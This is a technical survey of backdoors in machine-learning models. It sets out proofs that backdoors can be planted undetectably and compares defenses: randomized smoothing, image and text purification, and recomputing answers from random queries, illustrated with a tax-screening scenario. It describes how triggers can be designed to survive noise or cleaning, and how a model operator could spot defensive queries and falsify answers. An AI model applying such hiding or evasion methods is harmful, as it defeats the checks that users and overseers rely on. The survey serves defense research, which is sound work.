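# Defending against undetectable backdoors: neutralizing triggers at run time and flagging anomalous computation

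## Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden change that makes the model misbehave on inputs carrying a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a whole input or a feature of one, such as a phrase in a prompt or a pattern of pixels in an image. Anyone who trains a model can plant a backdoor in it, and often so can anyone with access to its training data or its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Researchers have planted backdoors in test models and developed ways to detect them since at least 2017, and neither attackers nor defenders have gained a lasting lead.

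Hidden backdoors are a problem whenever one party relies on another's model, and the problem is hardest when the two distrust each other. A state seeking assurance about a rival state's model (the verifying state) cannot count on the developer's good faith, and the developer may have the money and expertise to hide a backdoor with the best known methods. The verifying state therefore needs to know how well an attacker can hide a backdoor in principle, and what a defender can still do about a backdoor it cannot find.

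*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with tax returns. The US tax authority, the IRS, wants a model to screen tax filings. A human auditor will review any filing the model marks as suspicious, and the IRS will approve the rest without further checks. The IRS lacks the expertise to build the model, so it hires a company called Eve, which delivers one that judges 90% of randomly chosen filings correctly. Eve has also planted a backdoor. In one version, the model passes every filing from people on a secret list, so the trigger is the filer's identity. In another, any filing can be changed slightly so that the model passes it, for example by writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Only Eve, which holds a secret key, can work out which change a given filing needs, and it sells that service to tax evaders.

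The IRS can confirm the 90% figure on a random sample of filings. The sample will almost certainly contain no triggered filing, so the IRS will learn nothing about the backdoor from this test.

### Inspecting a model, flagging an input, neutralizing a backdoor

The IRS could defend itself in three ways, which people often conflate when they discuss backdoors. Model inspection means deciding, without a suspect input to examine, whether the model has a backdoor. Flagging means deciding at run time whether a new filing activates a backdoor. Neutralization, which the theory papers call mitigation, means making any backdoor harmless without finding out whether one exists.

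A defender who cannot find a backdoor by inspection may still be able to neutralize its trigger or flag anomalous computation at run time, because the defender has different information in each task and needs a different answer.

An inspector has only the model and must find signs of a trigger that the attacker chose secretly from an enormous set of possible inputs. At run time, the attacker has to submit a triggered input for the attack to work, so the defender has that input and only needs to decide whether it contains a trigger. For some of the backdoors that theorists have proved undetectable by inspection, seeing one triggered input is enough to let an observer activate the backdoor on any other input. Flagging triggered inputs is still not easy in general. Theorists have modeled it as a game between attacker and defender, and the defender wins in some settings and loses in others.

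The cryptographer Or Zamir compares neutralizing a backdoor to washing hands. Washing removes any pathogens and does no harm if there are none, so nobody needs to detect them first. The counterpart for a model is a procedure that wraps around it and returns essentially the same answers whether or not the model has a backdoor. In the version that Goldwasser and colleagues worked out in 2024, the guarantee rests on assumptions about the ground truth, meaning the correct input-output relation that the model is meant to approximate. They assume nothing about the model that the defender cannot check directly, so the guarantee holds however well the attacker disguised the backdoor.

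The soap analogy makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Soap has little downside, whereas neutralizing a backdoor can reduce accuracy or take extra computing time, and it works only for ground truths of a suitable kind. The IRS also doesn't learn whether Eve cheated. A state in the same position would be safer but would have no evidence of a violation to confront its rival with.

A defender's options also depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the defender can only send inputs and read outputs, as the IRS would if it used the model through Eve's servers. With white-box access, the defender has the model's full weights and can observe its internal computation. White-box access may still not be enough to find a backdoor, even though the backdoor must be somewhere in the weights.

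### The theorems of 2022

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) from a defender with black-box access, and in certain simple networks even from a defender with white-box access.

The proofs turn on a precise notion of "undetectable". Imagine two workshops. One runs an agreed training procedure honestly. The other runs a variant that plants a backdoor and produces a secret key for using it. Someone tosses a coin, takes a model from one workshop or the other and hands it to an inspector, who has to say where it came from. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient inspector can do meaningfully better than guessing. In symbols, with $M$ an honest model and $\tilde M$ a backdoored one, every efficient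 program $D$ that outputs 1 for "backdoored" satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde M)=1]-\Pr[D(M)=1]\right|\le \text{negl}.$$

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negl" is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of that size.

This definition covers every efficient method of inspection, including methods that nobody has invented yet, so a better scanner will not help. It also guarantees that the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise a simple accuracy test would tell them apart. The two models need not be identical, though, and an inspector with unlimited time might well tell them apart. The definition always compares the backdoored model with the output of some particular honest procedure, which will matter for more recent work.

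The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure, and an inspector who can only query the model cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. Even someone who can read the weights has no efficient way, without the key, to find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Watching the backdoor in use also does not help an outsider produce new triggers, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. However, they did not try to hide the mechanism from white-box inspection, and according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), a defender who has the weights can discover it easily.

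The white-box theorems close that gap, but for a much narrower class of models. They cover networks with one hidden layer, where the developer draws the features at random and training adjusts only how the network combines them. For one such method, random Fourier features, no efficient inspector can tell a backdoored network from an honest one, even with every weight and all the training data. For an input with $d$ components, the change that activates the backdoor has size about $d^{\varepsilon}$, where the attacker can fix $\varepsilon$ at any small positive value. Slightly altered inputs can also make an ordinary model misclassify them, but these adversarial examples need a change of about $\sqrt d$. Leaving constants aside, with a million components and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sizes are roughly 4 for the backdoor and 1,000 for the adversarial example. A similar theorem holds for random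 networks built from ReLUs, a standard component that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero.

In these white-box cases, the developer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the developer trained the model as promised would therefore not protect a client unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

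These are proofs of concept. Developers do not build modern systems by freezing random features and training one layer on top, and as of 2022 nobody had shown that white-box undetectability extended to ordinary deep networks.

### What 2026 added

The largest step since then is *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). Its theorem covers deep feedforward networks, in which data passes through many layers in one direction, under three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers together must not stretch or shrink distances by more than a bounded factor, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, as pixel values are. Large language models do not meet these conditions because they learn their first layer along with the rest.

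Within them, the theorem is stronger than earlier ones because the undetectability is statistical, meaning that it holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$, no test can distinguish honest from backdoored models with an advantage of more than about $\sqrt{m/n}$. For a ten-thousandfold compression, this is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

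This kind of backdoor can escape even an inspector with unlimited computing power because the weights contain no foreign object to find. For any input, the key gives its holder a different input that the model treats as almost the same, which could be used to slip something harmful past a filter. Honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest developer ends up with nearly the same network as the honest one and knows something extra about it.

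Bogdanov and colleagues also identify a weakness in the earlier Fourier-feature result. Its backdoor is undetectable, but someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as powerful as those the key provides. In Bogdanov and colleagues' own networks, the key holder's advantage grows exponentially with the compression ratio $n/m$.

Other work covers models closer to those in actual use, but with less certainty. Eggen and colleagues extended the idea to ResNet and Vision Transformer networks, two standard designs for classifying images. They reduce detection to a statistical test between two unknown distributions of weights, and conjecture, plausibly but without proof, that nobody can carry out that test in practice. They also examine a 2026 proof by Choudhary and colleagues for image classifiers that have already been trained. The honest model used for comparison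 in that proof is the trained network with random noise added to its weights, and a developer who released such a model would have to explain the noise. An earlier result by Kalavasis and colleagues covers some language models but has a similar drawback. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that even the honest models in it must contain scrambled circuits that ordinary training would not produce. For language models as companies now train them, no one has proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient white-box inspection.

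Many of the backdoors in the experimental literature come from poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples whose labels teach the model to react to the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is infeasible to reconstruct if the rule enters training only through such labels. Suppose training on $m$ labeled examples produces a model that reacts to triggers and to little else. Then the training procedure is a way of learning the trigger rule from $m$ examples, so a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same procedure and use the resulting model to tell triggers from ordinary inputs. The defender's error rate will be no higher than the larger of the backdoor's rates of missed triggers and false activations.

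Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This result is useful against attackers who can only contaminate data, but less so against a developer, who can also choose the random numbers or write to the weights directly. The undetectability theorems use these methods. The defender also needs labeled examples of triggers, which white-box access alone does not supply. The result covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

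### The assumptions underneath

Nobody has proved outright that any of the problems used in modern cryptography is hard. Most of the undetectability results therefore show only that if a certain problem has no efficient solution, no efficient inspector can find the backdoor.

| Result | Models covered | Inspector's access | What undetectability rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
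| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Random Fourier features, one hidden layer | White-box | Hardness of problems on arbitrary lattices |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Random ReLU networks, one hidden layer | White-box | Hardness of sparse PCA, by way of planted clique |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | Deep feedforward networks under three conditions | White-box | No hardness assumption; the owner's exclusive power needs lattice hardness |
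| Eggen and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet and Vision Transformer image classifiers | White-box | A conjecture about the weights of trained networks |

As far as anyone has disclosed, these assumptions still stand, even though AI systems overturned several beliefs about hard problems in the second half of 2026. The documents on the new findings do not discuss backdoors, so the connection has to be worked out from the mathematics.

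The black-box theorem rests on the safest assumption, which is only that some one-way function exists, meaning a calculation that is easy to perform and infeasible to reverse. Breaking a particular scheme does not refute that assumption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an AI-found attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, but someone planting a backdoor could use a different scheme. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which set a minimum on the time needed to solve a basic class of logic problems. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that this refutation does not show that P equals NP, a result that would rule out one-way functions.

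A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the hard problem is to find a short step from one grid point to another. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that cryptographers use both unstructured lattices and structured ones, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems far faster than previously thought possible when the structured components are extremely large. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and that other results in the same collection strengthen the case for them. The Fourier-feature theorem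 relies on arbitrary lattices, with no special structure, so the new algorithm does not appear to affect it. The algorithm also does not appear to affect the lattice assumption that Bogdanov and colleagues use.

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, but they said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Two of those standards rely on structured lattices. An efficient attack on arbitrary lattices would break them too, so the findings probably do not threaten the lattice assumptions behind the backdoor theorems. Outsiders cannot check this until the companies publish more.

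The ReLU result depends on planted clique, a problem from a different part of mathematics. The task is to find a hidden group of $k$ mutually connected points in an otherwise random network of $n$ points, and researchers conjecture that no efficient method exists when $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), decades of effort had produced no such method as of September. It is unknown whether the undisclosed weaknesses affect this problem.

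If the lattice assumptions failed, inspectors might be able to detect the Fourier-feature backdoors. The failure would not help them detect backdoors in the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, because the honest and dishonest models are nearly identical. But outsiders might then be able to find the colliding inputs too, so the developer would no longer be the only one able to use them.

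## Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of the input

Many backdoors rely on a small change to the input that greatly changes the output, like writing "E" for "East" in a tax filing. A defender can reduce the effect of such a change by querying the model on many slightly different versions of the input and combining the answers, a method called randomized smoothing. Researchers developed it to defend against adversarial examples, and the 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors also proposed using it to neutralize such backdoors.

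For an input with $d$ numerical components, such as the pixel values of an image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a noise width $\sigma$.
2. Draw a random number for each component from a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add it to that component.
3. Query the model on this noisy copy and record the answer. Repeat with fresh noise as often as the required precision demands.
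4. Average the answers if they are scores, or take the most common one if they are categories.

The defender then uses the combined answer in place of the model's answer to the original input. The defender needs only black-box access, and the model can have any design. The number of queries depends on the precision the defender wants, not on the size of the input. For scores between −1 and 1, by a standard statistical bound, about 1,060 queries are enough to get within 0.1 of the true average with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 are enough to get within 0.01.

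### What the noise guarantees

The theorem that Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 covers models that output a score between −1 and 1. Write $M$ for the model, $\bar M$ for its smoothed version and $f^*$ for the ground truth. Distance here is straight-line distance: square the change in every component, add up the squares and take the root. Suppose that $f^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Then for any inputs $x$ and $y$,

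$$|\bar M(x)-\bar M(y)|\le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|,$$

$$\text{err}(\bar M)\le \text{err}(M)+2L\sigma\sqrt d,$$

where err is the average gap between a model's score and the ground truth.

The first bound holds for every model, including one that an attacker built to defeat it. The noisy copies of $x$ and $y$ form a cloud around each point. If $x$ and $y$ are close together compared with $\sigma$, the two clouds overlap almost completely, so both averages draw on nearly the same queries. The attacker controls the answers, but any given point gets the same answer whichever cloud it came from. Only the part where the clouds do not overlap can make the averages differ, and for a given $x$ and $y$ its size depends only on the defender's noise. The constant $e\sqrt2\approx 3.84$ is larger than necessary, and an exact calculation of the overlap replaces it with $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$.

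This argument requires the model to be a fixed function, because a developer who runs the model on its own servers could notice a burst of nearly identical queries and answer them all with the output the trigger is meant to produce.

The second bound limits the loss of accuracy and depends on the ground truth. A typical noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, and the correct answer can change by $L\sigma\sqrt d$ over that distance. The factor of 2 allows for inputs near the edge of the region, where noise moves some copies outside it. If the correct answer changes sharply between neighboring inputs, smoothing will erase that change along with the backdoor, however good the model is.

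The requirement that inputs be spread evenly is also strong, and photographs do not meet it. A defender who doubts these assumptions can still smooth the model and measure its accuracy on trusted, labeled data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is safe because the first bound holds even if the second does not.

If the model's average error is $\varepsilon$ and $L$ is at most $d^{-3/4}$, the suggested setting $\sigma=\varepsilon d^{1/4}$ at most triples the error. For example, a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$. If the model's average error is 0.05, $\sigma$ is about 0.98 and the error after averaging is at most 0.15. In return, a shift shorter than about 0.064 cannot move the score by more than 0.25.

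That is very little protection. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.064 amounts to changing one color value of one pixel by 16 steps out of 255. The sharper constant raises the limit to about 0.31, still less than a full change to a single value. For inputs of zeros and ones, Goldwasser and colleagues say the same result protects against a number of flipped entries that grows like $\sqrt d$. This is true for large enough $d$, but with an error of 0.05 and the theorem's own constant, an input needs about nine billion entries for the guarantee to cover a single flip.

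### Certifying an answer by majority vote

For models that output categories, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that depends on how decisive the vote is. Let $p$ be the probability, above one half, that a noisy copy of the input receives the winning category. Then every input within distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

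has the same winner. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64.

A defender can apply this to an input that may contain a trigger. If the trigger shifted the original input by less than 0.64, it did not change the smoothed model's answer.

The defender cannot know $p$ exactly and has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Answering without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per image and gave 65% accuracy, though the procedure declined to answer for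 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it declined for only 1%. An attacker can craft inputs that split the vote and make the procedure abstain. The IRS could tolerate these abstentions because it would send those filings to a human auditor.

Larger radii cost accuracy, as the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show:

| Radius | Correct with no attack | Correct and certified at that radius | Noise width $\sigma$ |
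|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A shift of length 1.0 could change one pixel value by 255 steps, a hundred values by 25 steps each, or a thousand values by 8 steps each.

The radius formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For any longer shift, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that has the same vote shares at the original input but a different winner at the shifted one. This worst case may be too pessimistic when the concern is accidental weakness, but a malicious developer can choose to supply that classifier.

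Their accuracy figures also come from models trained on noisy images. Heavily noised photographs look so unlike clean ones that a model trained only on clean photographs may not recognize them. A defender who receives a finished model must therefore retrain it, clean up each noisy copy before passing it to the model, or ask the developer to train with noise.

With voting, the certified radius shrinks to nearly zero for inputs where the vote is almost evenly split, and every classifier that uses more than one category has such inputs. The 2022 bound on averaged scores applies to every input, including those where the vote would be close. This advantage is limited, because a user who must approve or reject a filing has to set a cutoff, and filings that score near the cutoff are again easy to push across.

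### Long triggers and corrupted neighborhoods

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that an attacker can get past the noise by using a trigger that shifts the input further than the certified radius. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can plan for a larger change, and can even use error-correcting codes to build a backdoor that keeps working when the defender adds noise, as long as the noise is small compared with the trigger. The defender can add more noise, but only up to a point. Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that with $\sigma = 0$ the smoothed model is the original model, and that as $\sigma$ grows without limit it gives the same answer to every input. An attacker may therefore be able to hide a backdoor that can be disabled only by adding so much noise that the model becomes useless.

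Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a defender should be able to catch larger changes by other means. This is doubtful for images, because the length of a shift is a poor measure of how visible it is. A common trigger in experiments is a 9-by-9 square of random pixels stuck onto a photograph. If it changes each of its 243 color values by a third of the full range, the shift has a length of about 5.2, which is beyond the largest radius in the table. A person might well notice that square but overlook a faint cartoon blended over a whole 256-by-256 image at 10% opacity. Yet the cartoon produces a longer shift, at least about 15 if the cartoon and the photograph differ by a third of the full range on average.

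A malicious developer can also corrupt the model throughout the neighborhood of a chosen input. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from this failure that smoothing is not an effective defense against malicious backdoors. Eve, for example, can make the model pass a filing from anyone on her secret list of favored taxpayers, along with every slightly altered version of that filing. All the noisy copies then get the same wrong answer, so the vote is unanimous and the defender computes a large certified radius around a false result. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees only that the answer is constant nearby, whether or not it is correct.

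Eve loses almost no measured accuracy by corrupting such a region, since it contains a tiny share of all filings. With images, the attacker may not have to change any answers on other clean pictures, because noisy pictures are so different from clean ones. The attacker also doesn't need to control the training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues cite 2024 work by Schneider and colleagues in which poisoned training data alone defeated smoothing.

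Adding more noise can help against a long trigger, until accuracy collapses. But if the neighborhood of the input is corrupted, the defender needs answers from outside it, so the 2024 paper draws its queries from the whole input distribution.

### Results on planted image backdoors

Recent experiments on image backdoors mostly drop the vote. The defender adds noise or blur to the picture, uses a separate generative model to restore the lost detail, and passes the restored picture to the suspect model. The suspect model therefore never receives noisy images. However, the defender loses the certificate and can rely only on test results.

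The amount of noise needed to break a trigger depends on the trigger's form. SampDetox, an earlier defense of this kind, sets the noise according to how much a trigger alters the overall structure of the image. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, found that this rule can fail when a trigger replaces a few pixels. Such a trigger hardly alters the overall structure, so SampDetox may apply only light noise, but the replaced pixels withstand it and the backdoor still fires. Nearly invisible changes across the image, such as a slight warping, break more easily.

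Li and colleagues therefore use three treatments in turn. The first uses a network to find conspicuous patches and paint over them. The second uses another network to separate out patterns blended across the whole picture. The third adds light noise and then applies a single restoration step to deal with any remaining faint triggers. In tests against 11 attacks, this lowered the attack success rate by an average of 33.25% compared with earlier black-box defenses, and raised accuracy on triggered images by 29.64%. It also ran up to 111 times faster than those defenses. SampDetox needs more than 100 restoration steps per image, which Li and colleagues say makes each answer over 1,000 times slower. Their own method never queries the suspect model while cleaning an image, but it needs a small set of trusted data.

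*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) needs no trusted examples of the task. Before the system blurs an image, an independent model tags its contents with words such as "church", "tower" and "cloudy". An image generator then rebuilds the blurred picture, guided by the tags and a more detailed numerical description. In one example, a pixel trigger makes the suspect model classify a church as a dog. The tagging model does not have this backdoor, so "dog" is not among its tags and nothing prompts the generator to draw one.

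Yu and colleagues tested this method on image classifiers with five kinds of trigger, on CLIP (a model that links images to text) and on a model that sharpens low-resolution pictures. They report that it reliably removed the backdoors in all three settings while keeping the images' content. The defender has to trust the tagging model completely, since a backdoor in that model would undermine the defense.

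These results are encouraging for defense against ordinary poisoning attacks. In Yu and colleagues' classifier tests, for example, the attacker had altered 5% of the training images and used a standard, published trigger. But a state-backed developer could study the cleaning method and design a trigger to survive it. The trigger could be part of the picture's content, such as a particular kind of hat, which a method designed to preserve content would probably leave in place.

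Some researchers are trying to recover guarantees specifically for backdoors. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines randomness in training with smoothing at run time, and derives a single certificate covering both poisoned training data and altered inputs. Its experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) likewise smooths the whole process of training and answering. Both approaches require the defender to control training, so they can help a company that trains its own model on data from the internet, but not a state that receives a rival's finished model.

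### Deleting, replacing and paraphrasing words

Words are discrete, so a defender can't add a small amount of Gaussian noise to text. The 2022 theorem has a counterpart for strings of bits, where the defender flips bits at random and measures distance by the number of flips. Defenses for language models similarly delete, mask, replace or reorder some of the words in a prompt, or paraphrase the whole prompt.

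He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, provide the closest text version of the full procedure. They measure distance by counting token insertions, deletions and substitutions, and swaps of neighboring tokens. Tokens are the words or word fragments a language model processes. Changing tokens at random throughout a text would ruin it, so their system first searches for suspicious passages by altering one segment at a time and recording how much the model's output probabilities change. It then concentrates the random edits on the segments with the largest effect and takes a majority vote over 20 runs.

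The guarantee depends on the probability that the edits change every token of the trigger. If the system alters each trigger token with probability $\omega$, it alters all $n$ with probability $\omega^n$. Even when the vote is otherwise unanimous, the proof works only if $\omega^n$ exceeds one half. The guarantee therefore covers triggers of up to six tokens when $\omega = 0.9$, but only up to three when $\omega = 0.8$. The system has to find the passage that contains the trigger, because the model couldn't be expected to answer sensibly if 90% of the entire prompt were altered.

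In tests on three text-classification tasks, He and colleagues reduced the strongest attack's success rate to 24% to 27% on LLaMA3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on ordinary text was 89% to 92%. On BERT, a much smaller and older model, the same attack succeeded 37% to 45% of the time. These rates are hard to reconcile with the certificates, which for BERT cover changes to about a third of the tokens on average. The certificates depend on the assumption that the smoothed model agrees with a clean one on untriggered text, and He and colleagues say their procedure only approximates this.

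Besides editing text, the defense fine-tunes the suspect model and adds noise to the weights of its last ten layers, which requires white-box access. On one of the three tasks, leaving out the weight smoothing raised the attack success rate on BERT from 45% to 51%. A defender who can only query the model should expect results at least that much worse.

Simpler methods make stronger assumptions about the trigger. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes two earlier ones. One deletes words one at a time and checks how the response changes, which works only if the trigger is a single word. The other translates the prompt into German and back, which is meant to remove the trigger while keeping the meaning. Both compare responses using a numerical similarity score. A majority vote is hard to apply to open-ended answers because a chatbot rarely produces the same paragraph twice.

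Paraphrasing can fail almost completely as a defense. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) plants a backdoor triggered by an emoji in models that write by filling in masked words over several passes. After paraphrasing, the attack success rate was still 94.92%, only slightly lower than before. Randomly dropping words from the prompt also worked poorly, because it lowered the quality of the answers too much for the protection it gave. A trigger based on a prompt's meaning should be even harder to remove by paraphrasing, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

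### An untested case

The image and text experiments above all use backdoors from the practical literature, with no proof that inspection must fail. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) have since used ordinary scientific software to build a provably undetectable backdoor in a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input. With the correct key, the backdoor flipped 87% of the classifier's answers at first and 99.9% after an adjustment, while a set of statistical tests detected no difference from clean models. Collins and colleagues did not try smoothing against it, although they note that doing so would take only more experiments and no new theory.

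A rough calculation suggests that smoothing would do badly. The trigger in the main test shifts the input by $2\sqrt{10}\approx 6.3$. To certify an answer against that shift with $p = 0.9$, the defender would need noise of width $\sigma\approx 4.9$. But this type of model computes rapidly varying cosines of its input, and noise of width 0.1 already shrinks the average of a typical cosine to a few millionths of its original size. The noise would probably destroy the model's useful predictions long before it was wide enough to certify answers against the trigger.

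## Recomputing an answer from random queries

An attacker can corrupt the answers to every input near a chosen target without anyone noticing, but a routine accuracy test would expose corruption across a large share of all inputs. For some tasks, a defender can therefore query a few random inputs instead of the target and use their answers to compute the answer they need. Computer scientists call such tasks random self-reducible and have used this property since the 1980s to get correct results from faulty programs.

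In the slides for the 2026 MIT lecture that Alam and Saalmann wrote up, Neekon Vafa explains the idea with a calculator that has occasional bugs. A user wants to compute 595 + 1431 but worries that the calculator gets this sum wrong. The user picks a random number $r$ and enters $(595 + r) + (1431 - r)$ instead. The $r$ cancels, so the correct result is still 2026, but the calculator adds two different numbers. The user repeats this many times, with a new random $r$ each time, and takes the most common result.

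This works if the bugs are scattered at random, but it can fail if someone planted them, because every pair the user enters adds up to 2026. Suppose the calculator handles numbers from 0 to 9,999 and then starts again at 0. Only one pair in 10,000 has that sum, so an attacker could corrupt the answers to all such pairs and still leave the calculator 99.99% accurate.

The user can fix this by disguising the two numbers separately. They draw random numbers $r$ and $s$, ask the calculator for $(595 + r) + (1431 + s)$ and for $r + s$, and subtract the second result from the first. Each query on its own is a uniformly random pair, so it reveals nothing about the sum the user wants. If the calculator is wrong on 5% of all pairs, both results are right at least 90% of the time, wherever the attacker put the errors. The example is a bit circular because the user must do the shifting and subtracting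 without the calculator, but with a model, those steps are much easier than the task itself.

### A quadratic modulo 101

The same trick works for polynomials. Let the ground truth $f$ be a polynomial of degree 2 in $n$ variables, with all arithmetic modulo 101, so that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The developer delivers a model $M$ that is wrong on at most one input in nine, and may have chosen those inputs maliciously. To find $f(x^*)$ for a particular input $x^*$, the defender proceeds as follows:

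1. Draw a random vector $b$, with each component between 0 and 100. The points $x^* + tb$ for $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ lie on a random line through $x^*$.
2. Query the model at $t = 1$, $2$ and $3$.
3. Combine the three answers using the formula below.
4. Repeat with fresh lines and take the most common result.

Along the line, $f$ becomes a polynomial $p(t)$ of degree at most 2 in the single variable $t$, and $p(0)$ is the answer the defender wants. Three values determine such a polynomial, and

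$$p(0)=3p(1)-3p(2)+p(3).$$

For example, let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+3x_1x_2+5$ and $x^*=(4,7)$, where the correct answer is 105, or 4 modulo 101. If the defender draws $b=(10,20)$, the three queries are $(14,27)$, $(24,47)$ and $(34,67)$. A model that is correct at these points returns 22, 26 and 16, and $66-78+16=4$. The attacker could have changed the model's output at $(4,7)$ and every point around it without affecting this result.

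Because 101 is prime, each of the three queries is uniformly random over all possible inputs, whatever $x^*$ is. Each therefore gets a wrong answer with probability at most 1/9. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities, even though the queries depend on each other, so all three are right with probability at least 2/3. With 101 lines, which take 303 queries, the majority is wrong less than 0.4% of the time. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender needs $d+1$ points per line and a model that errs on at most $1/(3(d+1))$ of inputs.

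The number of queries does not depend on the number of variables, $n$. A quadratic in 1,000 variables has 501,501 coefficients, and a defender fitting it from scratch would need about that many labeled examples. A defender who can query the model can reliably answer one question with 303 queries.

This guarantee, like that of smoothing, requires the model to be a fixed function. A developer who runs the model on its own servers could record the queries and look for ones that lie on the same line. Each query looks random alone, but three random points in many dimensions almost never lie on a line. The developer could then find the target, where the lines cross, and falsify the later answers to match.

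### What counts as a clean answer

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan built a general theory of neutralization on this idea in their 2024 paper on oblivious defense, which appeared at the theory conference STOC in June 2025. They view backdoors broadly. Many models can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes, and an attacker chooses one whose mistakes are useful to it.

The defense removes that freedom. For each task there is a distribution of clean models, called canonical, that does not depend on the model the developer delivers. It could be, for instance, whatever an honest training algorithm would have produced. A procedure is secure if its output looks like a draw from this canonical distribution for every sufficiently accurate model that the attacker might supply. If $\mathcal G$ is the distribution of the procedure's output and $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}$ the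 canonical one, the strongest version requires

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal G,\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}})\le \text{negl}(s).$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The defender sets the security parameter $s$, and a higher value gives more certainty but takes more work. For tasks with numerical answers, a weaker version is often enough. It requires that, for every input, the procedure's answer lie within a margin $\delta$ of the canonical answer, except with negligible probability.

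A canonical model can still be wrong. If the IRS had such a procedure, it would still approve some fraudulent filings and audit some honest people. But Eve would have almost no influence over which ones, so she would have nothing to sell.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of procedure. A global mitigator produces a clean model to replace the delivered one. A local mitigator takes a single input and returns only the answer for that input, as in the quadratic example, and can require far fewer resources. Either kind must require fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could just train one.

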